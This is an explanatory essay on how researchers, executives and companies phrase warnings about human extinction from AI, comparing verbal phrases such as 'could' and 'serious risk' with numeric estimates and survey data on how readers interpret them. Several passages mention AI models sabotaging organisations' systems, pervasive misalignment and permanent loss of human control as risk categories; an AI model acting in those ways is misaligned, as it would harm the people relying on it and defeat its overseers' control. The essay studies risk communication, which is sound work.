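# Words and Numbers in Public Statements on the Risk of Human Extinction from AI

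## Public warnings about AI extinction, in words and in numbers

Since 2023, many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and company executives have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Some express the likelihood as a *verbal probability*, a word or phrase such as "unlikely" or "a small chance". Others give a *numeric probability*, a number or range such as 10% or 5–20%. Still others say only that the danger deserves attention, without saying how likely it is.

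An exchange on the social network X in September 2026 included statements with and without numbers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". In the same thread, parts of which appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he hears the same people express fear. If Coxon is right, readers who take the public statements at face value will underestimate how much risk the speakers really see.

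Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, answered within two hours. He began, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", speaking for colleagues as well as himself and giving no number. In the next sentence, he put his personal estimate above 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, rightly treats the figure as one person's estimate. BBC News combined the two sentences in a headline, quoted in The Overspill (2026), reporting that Hubinger believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". Read literally, the headline gives the probability that extinction is possible, which is a weaker claim than Hubinger's. In the BBC report, Tom Gerken added that Hubinger called the risk from existing models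 "low" and that he did not explain how extinction would happen.

Other insiders described the risk in words. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction" and that more senior staff are more worried, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction", but gave a fairly gloomy verbal estimate of a broader risk, saying humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and keep to the narrow path between the bad outcomes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was returning to join its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s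 human extinction warning* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction was "not unreasonable". But he added in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

The exchange reached far more people than earlier warnings had. Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days, whereas a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since the public had turned against the industry's data centres by the time Coxon posted. The episode doesn't show that numbers spread further than words, because Coxon's opening post contained no percentage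 and drew a larger audience than Hubinger's reply, which gave one and had about 40 million views on 10 September.

The best-known earlier warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, gives no likelihood, in words or in numbers. Its single sentence calls for making it "a global priority" to mitigate "the risk of extinction from AI", alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The many signatories include Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People from outside the field also signed, among them Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the US congressman Ted Lieu.

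The organisers gave two reasons for keeping the statement short. People found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and a brief statement would open up discussion. It would also create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously, meaning that each expert would know that the others did, and that the others knew this too. Neither aim requires a probability. The sentence is a *priority claim*, meaning that it identifies a risk as deserving action but doesn't include an estimate of how likely the risk is.

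### Risk and p(doom)

The word "risk" is part of the difficulty. Risk analysts have traditionally used it to mean a combination of how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, traces this idea to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711. Some modern analysts want to replace probability in that definition with uncertainty. But in ordinary speech, "risk" often means only the likelihood, as in "a 10% risk of extinction".

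A "serious risk" can mean an outcome that is fairly likely or one that would be terrible. The difference rarely matters for a minor harm, but it matters a great deal for extinction. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.1% chance that everyone dies gives an expected loss of eight million lives, while a 25% chance gives two billion. Someone could reasonably call either a serious risk, and a listener who hears only that phrase cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends.

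*P(doom)* is the informal name for the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people can therefore give the same p(doom) but disagree about how likely extinction is.

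### Event, deadline and conditions

To compare two probabilities, a reader has to know which event each speaker meant, any date by which it would have to happen, and whether the speaker was assuming anything else.

Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% has been reported as the chance of different events. In an earlier interview that Fortune reported, he gave it as the chance that AI systems "take over", and called it a "wild guess". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, describes the same range as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, attaches it to societal collapse. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%. People might survive an AI takeover, and they would certainly survive some kinds of societal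 collapse. Hinton may well have meant different things on different occasions, but the range alone doesn't show which event he meant.

Deadlines matter as much. Harford draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and found that many experts avoid being wrong by being vague. "The economy may soon face a currency crisis" sounds authoritative but leaves "soon" and "crisis" undefined. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable and set a date. Harford notes that waiting to see is not an entirely satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die. Tetlock is now part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, so the upper limit is ten times higher for the later date.

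Estimates with different deadlines can be roughly compared by assuming a steady risk per decade. If the chance of extinction is 10% in every decade from 2026, for as long as people survive, the chance of surviving the 7.4 decades to 2100 is 0.9 to the power of 7.4, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of extinction. A 25% chance of extinction by 2100 works out at a little under 4% per decade. So "10% within a decade" can be a much more alarming claim than "25% by the end of the century", even though the percentage is smaller. The assumption of a steady rate is crude, since someone who thinks the danger peaks when a particular kind of system arrives would put most of the probability in a few years.

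Christiano's warning, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, has two conditions. If developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, "most people could die". A probability for the second step would not measure how likely the first is. For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that developers build such a system by 2036, and a 25% chance of extinction if they do. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. This person could truthfully give either 25% or 10% as their p(doom). Hubinger's post states no condition, so his figure is most naturally read as already allowing for everything that might happen, including a successful effort to prevent the disaster, though he did not say so.

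The table shows how far apart published figures can lie. They are examples, and other people have gone both lower and higher.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | None in the news account | Nolan |
| Sceptical group in a study cited in May 2026 | 0.1% | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Lohn |
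| Concerned group in the same study | 25% | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Lohn |
| Median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually accurate record), cited in May 2026 | 0.38% | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Lohn |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Zeteo |

Some of the spread comes from wording. In the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the figures of 0.1% and 25% as estimates of "existential catastrophes" in one place and of extinction in another. But differences in the question cannot explain the 250-fold gap between the two groups that gave those figures, because both took part in the same study. According to Lohn,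 the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

### What a reader can recover without a number

A statement without a number can still specify an event and a deadline. Coxon's has an event, the death of everyone, and a deadline, the end of the decade. The 2023 statement has an event but no deadline. Christiano's "meaningful risk" comes with both, though "the very near term" is a loose deadline. Readers can't work out the likelihood from any of these statements, even to within a factor of ten. Looking up what the speaker has said elsewhere sometimes helps, but it doesn't work for joint statements, because Hinton's 10% to 20% is his own estimate and not that of everyone who signed with him.

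Leaving out the number has advantages for the writer. People who would never agree on a figure can agree on a sentence, which is how the 2023 statement could carry so many names. A writer who has no estimate, like Wolfe, can still say something true. Critics also have less to dispute. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's 10% as "not grounded on science", an objection that is harder to make against "should be a global priority".

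If a warning gives no number, readers who want one will supply their own, and the writer can't control which one they choose. It is also hard to hold anyone to a forecast without a number, which was Tetlock's complaint about the experts. And if readers come to suspect, as Coxon does, that senior people soften their language for the press, they may not give a writer credit for careful wording.

People can still misunderstand a warning that includes a number. In October 2026 Hinton replied to Huang that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. He was using the figure to mean much the same thing as "serious risk". According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while people outside hear it as they would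 if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave those odds before takeoff.

Lohn gives an example of how a single figure can conceal that uncertainty. Someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and has to give the probability of rolling a star. One in three is a reasonable answer, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star. A listener who hears only "33%" doesn't learn that three sides are unseen.

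Even a rough figure, however, rules out some estimates. A legislator who reads Hubinger's post can tell that Hubinger rejects both the sceptics' 0.1% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, because a probability above 10% within ten years must also be above 10% by 2100. Marks's sentence, that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, is compatible with either of those figures and with 25%.

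## What each kind of phrase asserts

### Taking a statement apart

What a warning asserts depends on the event, the deadline, any conditions, whose belief it reports, and the word that expresses the likelihood. A missing deadline is fairly easy to spot, but readers can more easily overlook whose belief a sentence reports or misidentify the word that expresses the likelihood.

In one of the posts that Zeteo collected in September 2026, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind that June, wrote that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet". The event is the death of everyone, there is no deadline, and the only condition is that the researchers finish what they are building. Strictly speaking, the sentence is true if many researchers believe this, so someone who considers AI harmless could accept it.

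The word "could" expresses how likely extinction is. "Believe" describes the researchers' attitude to the claim, and a person can be quite sure that something has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. "Earnestly", which Coxon and Hubinger both put before "believe", expresses sincerity and doesn't raise the likelihood being claimed.

Critics sometimes report a belief that they may not share. In November 2026 a coalition signed a statement, printed in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which begins with the claim that Anthropic "warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control". Recursively self-improving AI is AI that builds better versions of itself. The critics attribute this warning to Anthropic, and it applies only if somebody builds such a system. People might survive both a concentration of power and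 a loss of human control.

### "Could" and "can"

Read literally, "AI could kill everyone" is true at any probability above zero. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 60% can both say it honestly, and a critic can contradict them only by claiming that extinction from AI is impossible.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Like "could", "potential for" asserts that harm is possible. The declaration gives no probability or date and doesn't mention extinction.

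People also use "can" to explain why something is dangerous. The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen has studied the language of uncertainty for about 40 years. His lecture on that work, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), describes a study of how people talk about risks such as mountain climbing and drinking. They always mentioned how bad the harm was, but they mentioned its probability or frequency in fewer than 10–15% of cases. Mostly they used "can", as in "you can fall and be killed". Yet the usual lists of numerical meanings for probability words leave out "can", and Teigen found that people use it for every degree of risk.

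### Why "can" goes with the worst outcome

Most research on verbal probabilities deals with events that either happen or don't, but Teigen's group studied how people use these phrases for outcomes that vary in size. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 online participants a bar chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted. The times ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and the middle value was the most common. Participants then completed the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours" with the number that seemed most natural. They did the same for how much weight people lost on a diet and how much jeans shrank.

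When the sentence began "It is possible", between 73% and 77% of participants, depending on the product, filled in the highest value on the chart. When it began "It is certain", between 76% and 80% chose the lowest. Participants could also add a modifier, and most used "up to" with "possible" and "at least" with "certain". Earlier experiments found the same preference for top values with "can" and "a chance", although only 5–10% of the batteries in those experiments lasted that long. Researchers call this the *extremity effect*: people use and understand words like "can" or "unlikely" for outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range.

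The effect can mislead listeners, who may not know that the speaker has picked a rare outcome. When Juanchich and colleagues gave 43 students the sentence "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours" without a chart and asked what probability the speaker had in mind, the average answer was 53%. Even the person who chose the outcome can later overestimate its probability. In a study of sea-level rise by Juanchich and Sirota, participants looked at a distribution and picked a rise of 45 cm as "possible", although it had a frequency of 10%. They later put its chance at 50%.

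The speaker's aim also matters. In another experiment, most participants chose the highest price when advising a landlord on what rent a flat could fetch, and most chose the lowest when advising a tenant on what a flat could cost.

Juanchich and colleagues did not find this effect in 2013 when they replaced the words with percentages. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, let 114 British residents choose both the probability phrase and the number of hours. Only about 15% of the resulting sentences used extreme values, and most people predicted the most common outcome. So people choose extreme values because of particular words, including "can", "possible" and "unlikely", not because they generally prefer extreme predictions. In further experiments, participants found extreme predictions more interesting than predictions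 of the most common outcome, but less useful.

Harm from AI also varies in size. Suppose a researcher considers the worst thing AI will do by 2050 and gives a 75% chance to limited harm, such as costly cyberattacks, 24% to a disaster that kills millions, and 1% to extinction. If a journalist asks what AI can do, a natural answer is the top of the range, "it could kill everyone", just as 3.5 hours was the natural answer for the battery. A reader who hasn't seen the range may suppose that the researcher expects extinction, or at least gives it a substantial chance. "AI could kill millions" would also have been true, and on these figures the chance of at least that much harm is 25%.

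This is inferred from experiments on other topics. Their participants had charts of known frequencies, which nobody has for AI. Experts who warn of extinction may also mean more than that it is possible, as Hubinger clearly did. Still, the sea-level result suggests that the effect is not limited to household goods.

People tend to use "unlikely" for outcomes that never occurred in the sample they were shown, although they translate the word as a probability of roughly 10–40% when they see it on its own. For example, when shown that no battery lasted more than 3.5 hours, they tend to say that a battery is unlikely to last four. Adding a percentage doesn't entirely prevent this. In *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, people still preferred values at the high end, including values above the maximum, when they were given the word and the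 percentage together. A speaker who calls extinction "unlikely" and means 20% may therefore lead some listeners to think that it won't happen at all.

### "Serious risk" and "serious possibility"

The word "serious" in "serious risk" can describe the chance of the outcome, its gravity, or both. If it describes only the gravity, any chance of extinction, however small, is a serious risk. "Significant risk" and Christiano's "meaningful risk" of losing control have the same ambiguity.

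The surrounding words sometimes show whether a phrase describes the chance of an outcome, its severity, or both. Hinton's comparison with a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing shows that by "serious risk" he meant the chance as well as the outcome. A denial can also narrow the meaning. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model "does not pose a significant risk" of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic must be denying that the chance is large, or that the chance and the harm combined are large, because it cannot mean that a catastrophe would be minor.

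In "serious possibility", unlike "serious risk", "serious" can only describe how large the chance is, because a possibility has no gravity of its own. The phrase still doesn't specify a number, as the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent discovered when he asked colleagues what they had meant by it. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can comfortably call it a serious risk, while calling it a serious possibility would stretch the phrase's usual meaning.

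A writer can test the phrase "serious risk" by replacing "risk" with "possibility". If the sentence now seems too strong, "serious" was describing how bad the outcome would be, and readers who thought it described how likely the outcome is would have been misled.

### Phrases with a floor and no ceiling

Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a p(doom) when asked for one on the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, saying that it was nonsense to put a probability on the risk. According to a listener's account in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he added, "What I do know is it is non-zero, that risk", and said that it was worth researching carefully.

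"Non-zero" is a *lower-bound phrase*, which puts the probability above some small level but sets no upper limit. Here that level is zero, so Hassabis ruled out only the view that AI cannot cause a catastrophe. His statement is consistent with a probability of one in a million or of 60%. Ruling out that one view may be all he needed to do in reply to somebody who calls the whole subject science fiction.

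"Non-negligible" and "non-trivial" imply a higher minimum probability, but that minimum depends on what the speaker would be willing to neglect. Most people would neglect a 1% chance of a train delay. But even a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and some people would refuse to neglect that. The same phrase can therefore imply a much lower minimum probability when the subject is extinction.

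None of these phrases literally sets an upper limit on the probability, though readers often infer one. Listeners generally expect a speaker to be as informative as the occasion requires, a principle that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Someone who thought extinction more likely than not would normally say so, so a listener who hears "non-zero" will probably conclude that the speaker has a small number in mind. That is a reasonable guess if the speaker is being open, but a poor one if the speaker is choosing words to sound sensible, as Coxon alleged of many executives.

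### Graded terms

"Unlikely", "likely" and their variants place a probability on a scale, so they can exclude high figures as well as low ones. Anthropic uses them in much of its case about its own models. One of the central claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's internal reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic set for it. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of situations.

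Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments. It concludes from each of two that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from each of the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate the catastrophic harm if the misalignment existed.

The order of these terms is clear, but the distances between them aren't, and the uncertainty grows when a reader combines them. Suppose that "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the same words mean 1% and 70%, the chance is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. Both readings are fair, but the first gives nearly seven times the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts even the modest claim about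 safeguards, because nobody is likely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, though he grants that "somewhat likely" is not that likely.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, "likely" can also mean the most typical one, whatever its probability. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed people charts of what a road project might cost. In one experiment, as Teigen recounts, 79% of participants called a cost between 100 and 110 million "likely", although that band covered only 16% of the distribution. Few said the same of equally large parts of the distribution at the low or high end. A forecaster who lists six ways the century could go and calls loss of control the "likely" one may likewise mean only that it is more probable than each of the other five.

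### Risk ratings from an AI company

Anthropic publishes overall ratings as well as claims about likelihood. The summary of its February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
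| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

"Very low but not negligible" is more informative than either half alone because it sets both an upper and a lower limit on the risk. The summary gives no figure for either limit, although Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In another assessment, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than before and didn't say by how much, so the risk could have grown by a tenth or become ten times as large.

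These ratings are for events other than extinction. The sabotage rating is for an AI model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the size of effect it means. If the background chance of catastrophe were 10%, sabotage on that scale would raise it to 15%, so a 1% chance of such sabotage would add 0.05 percentage points to the total.

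A "very low" risk rating can be consistent with a high p(doom). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of AI models taking actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Within a year, Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, had put the chance that AI kills everyone at above 10%. The report covers the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, while Hubinger's figure covers everything that any developer might build in the following decade.

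By August 2026 Anthropic was defining risk from misalignment as expected harm, which combines the chance of misalignment, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Under this definition, "low" is a stronger claim than "unlikely". Extinction with a probability of 0.1% is very unlikely, but few people would call the expected loss of life low.

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment that month from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the explanation that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic thought that its arguments still supported "very low" but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. The new rating therefore combined the estimate and the doubt about it in one word, while the February rating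 for novel weapons had stated them separately.

Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic could hardly have kept the old rating. Anthropic itself claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

Outsiders find it hard to dispute such ratings precisely. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the February rating of "very low" for automated research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Because the rating gave no number, METR could criticise the reasoning but could not show that the risk was understated by, say, a factor of five.

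### "The risk of extinction"

The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". The phrase "the risk of extinction" presupposes, in linguists' terms, that the risk exists. It takes this for granted so that the sentence can say something else about the risk, whereas "there is a risk of extinction" would assert that the risk exists, and a reader could disagree.

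Someone who says "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority" rejects the signatories' recommendation but still treats the risk as real. To deny that AI can cause extinction, they would have to object to the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" itself, for example by replying that there is no such risk.

The phrase "the risk of extinction" presupposes only that the probability is above zero, so it conveys the same thing as "non-zero" while drawing less attention to it. A call to make that risk a global priority may imply a larger probability, but the implication would come from the recommendation, not from the phrase itself.

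### Five phrases at five probabilities

The phrases are easiest to compare when they refer to the same event and deadline. Suppose five speakers put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows which of them could truthfully use each phrase.

| Phrase | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could cause human extinction" | True | True | True | True | True |
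| "There is a serious risk of extinction" | On one reading | On one reading | True | True | True |
| "There is a non-trivial chance of extinction" | Disputable | Disputable | True | True | True |
| "Extinction is unlikely" | True | True | True | False | False |
| "The risk of extinction from AI" (what the phrase presupposes) | True | True | True | True | True |

If "serious" describes the outcome, "serious risk" is true whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 1%. If it describes the chance, 0.1% looks too small and 1% is a matter of judgement. Many people would call a 1% chance of dying on a flight serious, and they might say the same of a 1% chance of extinction. "Non-trivial chance" is disputable at both figures because it depends on how small a chance the speaker considers trivial.

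Of the five phrases, only "unlikely" excludes the high figures. It is true at 0.1%, though a speaker with an estimate that low would usually say something stronger, such as "extremely unlikely". "Likely" would be false for the first three speakers and the one at 50%, but true in ordinary English at 90%. Official definitions can be narrower. The American intelligence standard that Teigen and colleagues cite reserves "likely" for 55–80%, which excludes 90%.

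A writer can narrow the range without using numbers by combining a phrase that implies a minimum probability with one that implies a maximum. "Extinction is unlikely, but there is a non-trivial chance of it" is clearly true at 10%, disputable at 0.1% and 1%, and false at 50% and 90%. Adding that AI "could" cause extinction would not rule out any of the remaining figures.

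## The numbers that different readers attach to a phrase

"AI could cause human extinction" is literally true even if the probability is 0.1%, but readers tend to take "could" to mean a much higher probability. In an online quiz of 19 phrases by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, more than 5,000 people gave "could happen" an average probability of 39.7%, according to Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*. The quiz showed the phrase on its own, with no mention of AI or extinction. Readers may attach a different number to a warning about a specific and terrible event, because their interpretation also depends on how grave the outcome is and whether the wording stresses that it may happen or that it may not.

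### Measuring a reading

The simplest method is the *translation task*, an experiment in which people give the number they think a phrase stands for. For example, someone sees "remote chance" and answers 5%. The answers are easy to average and compare, but people must choose one number for a phrase that may cover a wide range. The task also works better for people comfortable with percentages.

In a pairwise comparison, participants see two phrases and pick the one that conveys the higher probability, without assigning a number to either. Researchers can turn thousands of these choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each phrase a strength, *s*. The chance that a reader ranks phrase A above phrase B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)), which is 50% when the strengths are equal and approaches 100% as A's strength increases relative to B's.

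The AI model Claude Fable 5, working without human direction, fitted this statistical model to the quiz data in *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026). Claude estimated that a reader would rank "could happen" above "unlikely" 88% of the time, a gap in strength of about 2. The split between "could happen" and "might happen" was 51 to 49, a gap of about 0.04. So "could happen" differs clearly in meaning from "unlikely" but hardly at all from "might happen". But the scale contains no probabilities, and it would look the same if everyone thought "could happen" meant 10%.

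A membership function describes how well a phrase fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). To measure one, a researcher asks a reader to rate the fit at each of a series of probabilities. The ratings below are invented to show what these functions might look like.

| Phrase and reader | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A remote chance" | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
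| "A non-trivial chance", reader A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "A non-trivial chance", reader B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

For this reader, "a remote chance" fits best at 1%, and the fit is at least 0.5 from 0.1% to 10%. If asked to translate the phrase into a single number, the same person would probably answer 1%, which would not show that they also accept figures ten times lower and ten times higher.

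Reader A takes "non-trivial" literally, as fitting any probability that isn't too small, while reader B also infers an upper limit. Both might answer 10% when asked to translate the phrase into a number. If the speaker later explained that they had meant 60%, reader A would see no inconsistency, but reader B would feel misled.

In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked participants for the single number that best represented each phrase, the range of numbers that suited it, and the phrases that suited each of a series of numbers. The results of the three methods agreed closely, so a single number is a fair summary of an ordinary phrase such as "likely". However, the series of numbers ran from 5% to 95% in steps of five. Two of the published estimates for AI extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the sceptics' 0.1%, are far below 5%.

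### Kucharski's quiz

Kucharski calls his data CAPphrase, short for Comparative and Absolute Probability phrase dataset. As he explains in *CAPphrase*, respondents first compared nine different pairs of phrases, then one of those pairs again. They then gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of the 19 phrases, in random order, and could answer questions about their age, education, country and English. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, he writes that the largest open dataset he had previously found came from just over a hundred people.

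The table gives Thimons's figures, from 5,174 respondents, for the phrases closest to those in AI warnings. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers.

| Phrase | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost no chance" | 3.9% | 2% | 6.0 | 1–10% |
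| "Remote chance" | 8.7% | 5% | 9.9 | 1–20% |
| "Highly unlikely" | 9.2% | 5% | 12.4 | 1–20% |
| "Unlikely" | 19.0% | 20% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| "Could happen" | 39.7% | 40% | 18.2 | 15–60% |
| "Might happen" | 40.0% | 40% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| "May happen" | 41.9% | 40% | 17.0 | 20–60% |
| "Realistic possibility" | 57.0% | 60% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
| "Likely" | 72.6% | 75% | 10.3 | 60–85% |

The numbers readers attach to "could", "might" and "may" have the same median and nearly the same spread. An editor who changes "AI may cause extinction" to "AI could cause extinction" to make it more cautious probably doesn't change the number readers attach to it.

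People disagreed most about "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts use it for 40–50%, but the median respondent put it at 60%, and a quarter put it below 40%. Claude's analysis suggests that a sizeable minority read the phrase as a caveat, as if it meant "only a realistic possibility". The similar phrase "real possibility" drew an even wider range of answers, most of them between about 20% and 80%, from the 1,700 people surveyed in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018).

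"Highly unlikely" and "remote chance" have the same median, but answers for "highly unlikely" spread more widely, possibly because some people misread it as "highly likely". Kucharski mentions this kind of mistake, and in his analysis he excludes answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean. Thimons's table has 5,174 answers for every phrase, so it appears to include these outliers. People who skim a news story could make the same mistake, so a writer has some reason to prefer "remote chance".

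### How many readers go above 20% or below 5%

An average doesn't show how many people a phrase will alarm or reassure. The percentiles in Thimons's table set limits on the share of respondents who read a phrase as above 20% or below 5%. For "remote chance", the 90th percentile is 20%, so at most a tenth of respondents gave a figure above 20%. The median is 5% and the 10th percentile is 1%, so between a tenth and half gave a figure below 5%.

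| Phrase | Share reading it as above 20% | Share reading it as below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost no chance" | At most 10% | 50–90% |
| "Remote chance" | At most 10% | 10–50% |
| "Highly unlikely" | At most 10% | 10–50% |
| "Unlikely" | 10–50% | At most 10% |
| "Could happen", "might happen", "may happen" | 50–90% | At most 10% |
| "Realistic possibility" | At least 90% | At most 10% |

The limits for "could happen" are wide. As a rough estimate, about 83% of the answers would be above 20% if they followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation and people rounded to the nearest 5. A large majority of people like these would therefore misunderstand a researcher who says something "could happen" and means 1%. Someone who says "unlikely" and means 35% runs the opposite risk, since at least nine in ten respondents gave a lower figure.

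The data are much less informative about very small probabilities. The file contains only whole numbers, according to TidyTuesday's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), so somebody who thought "almost no chance" meant one in a thousand could appear only as 0 or 1. Kucharski reports that more than half of all answers were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one respondent in five rounded every answer. The 5% median for "remote chance" may partly reflect a habit of typing 5 for anything small. The dispute between the sceptics and the worried over AI extinction is mostly about the difference between 0.1% and 5%, which the quiz can barely measure.

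### Inconsistent answers from the same person

Some of the disagreement in the quiz is between a person's own answers. Everyone did both tasks, so Claude could check whether people's choices between two phrases matched the numbers they gave. The choice matched 99% of the time when a person's numbers for the two phrases were more than 40 points apart, but only 73% of the time when they were less than five points apart. For example, someone who put "might happen" at 40% and "could happen" at 43% would have roughly a one in four chance of picking "might happen" as the more probable.

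Kucharski also told BBC's More or Less (2026), in *How likely is 'likely'?*, that when people compared "might happen" with "could happen" again a few questions later, they would switch their answers somewhat arbitrarily.

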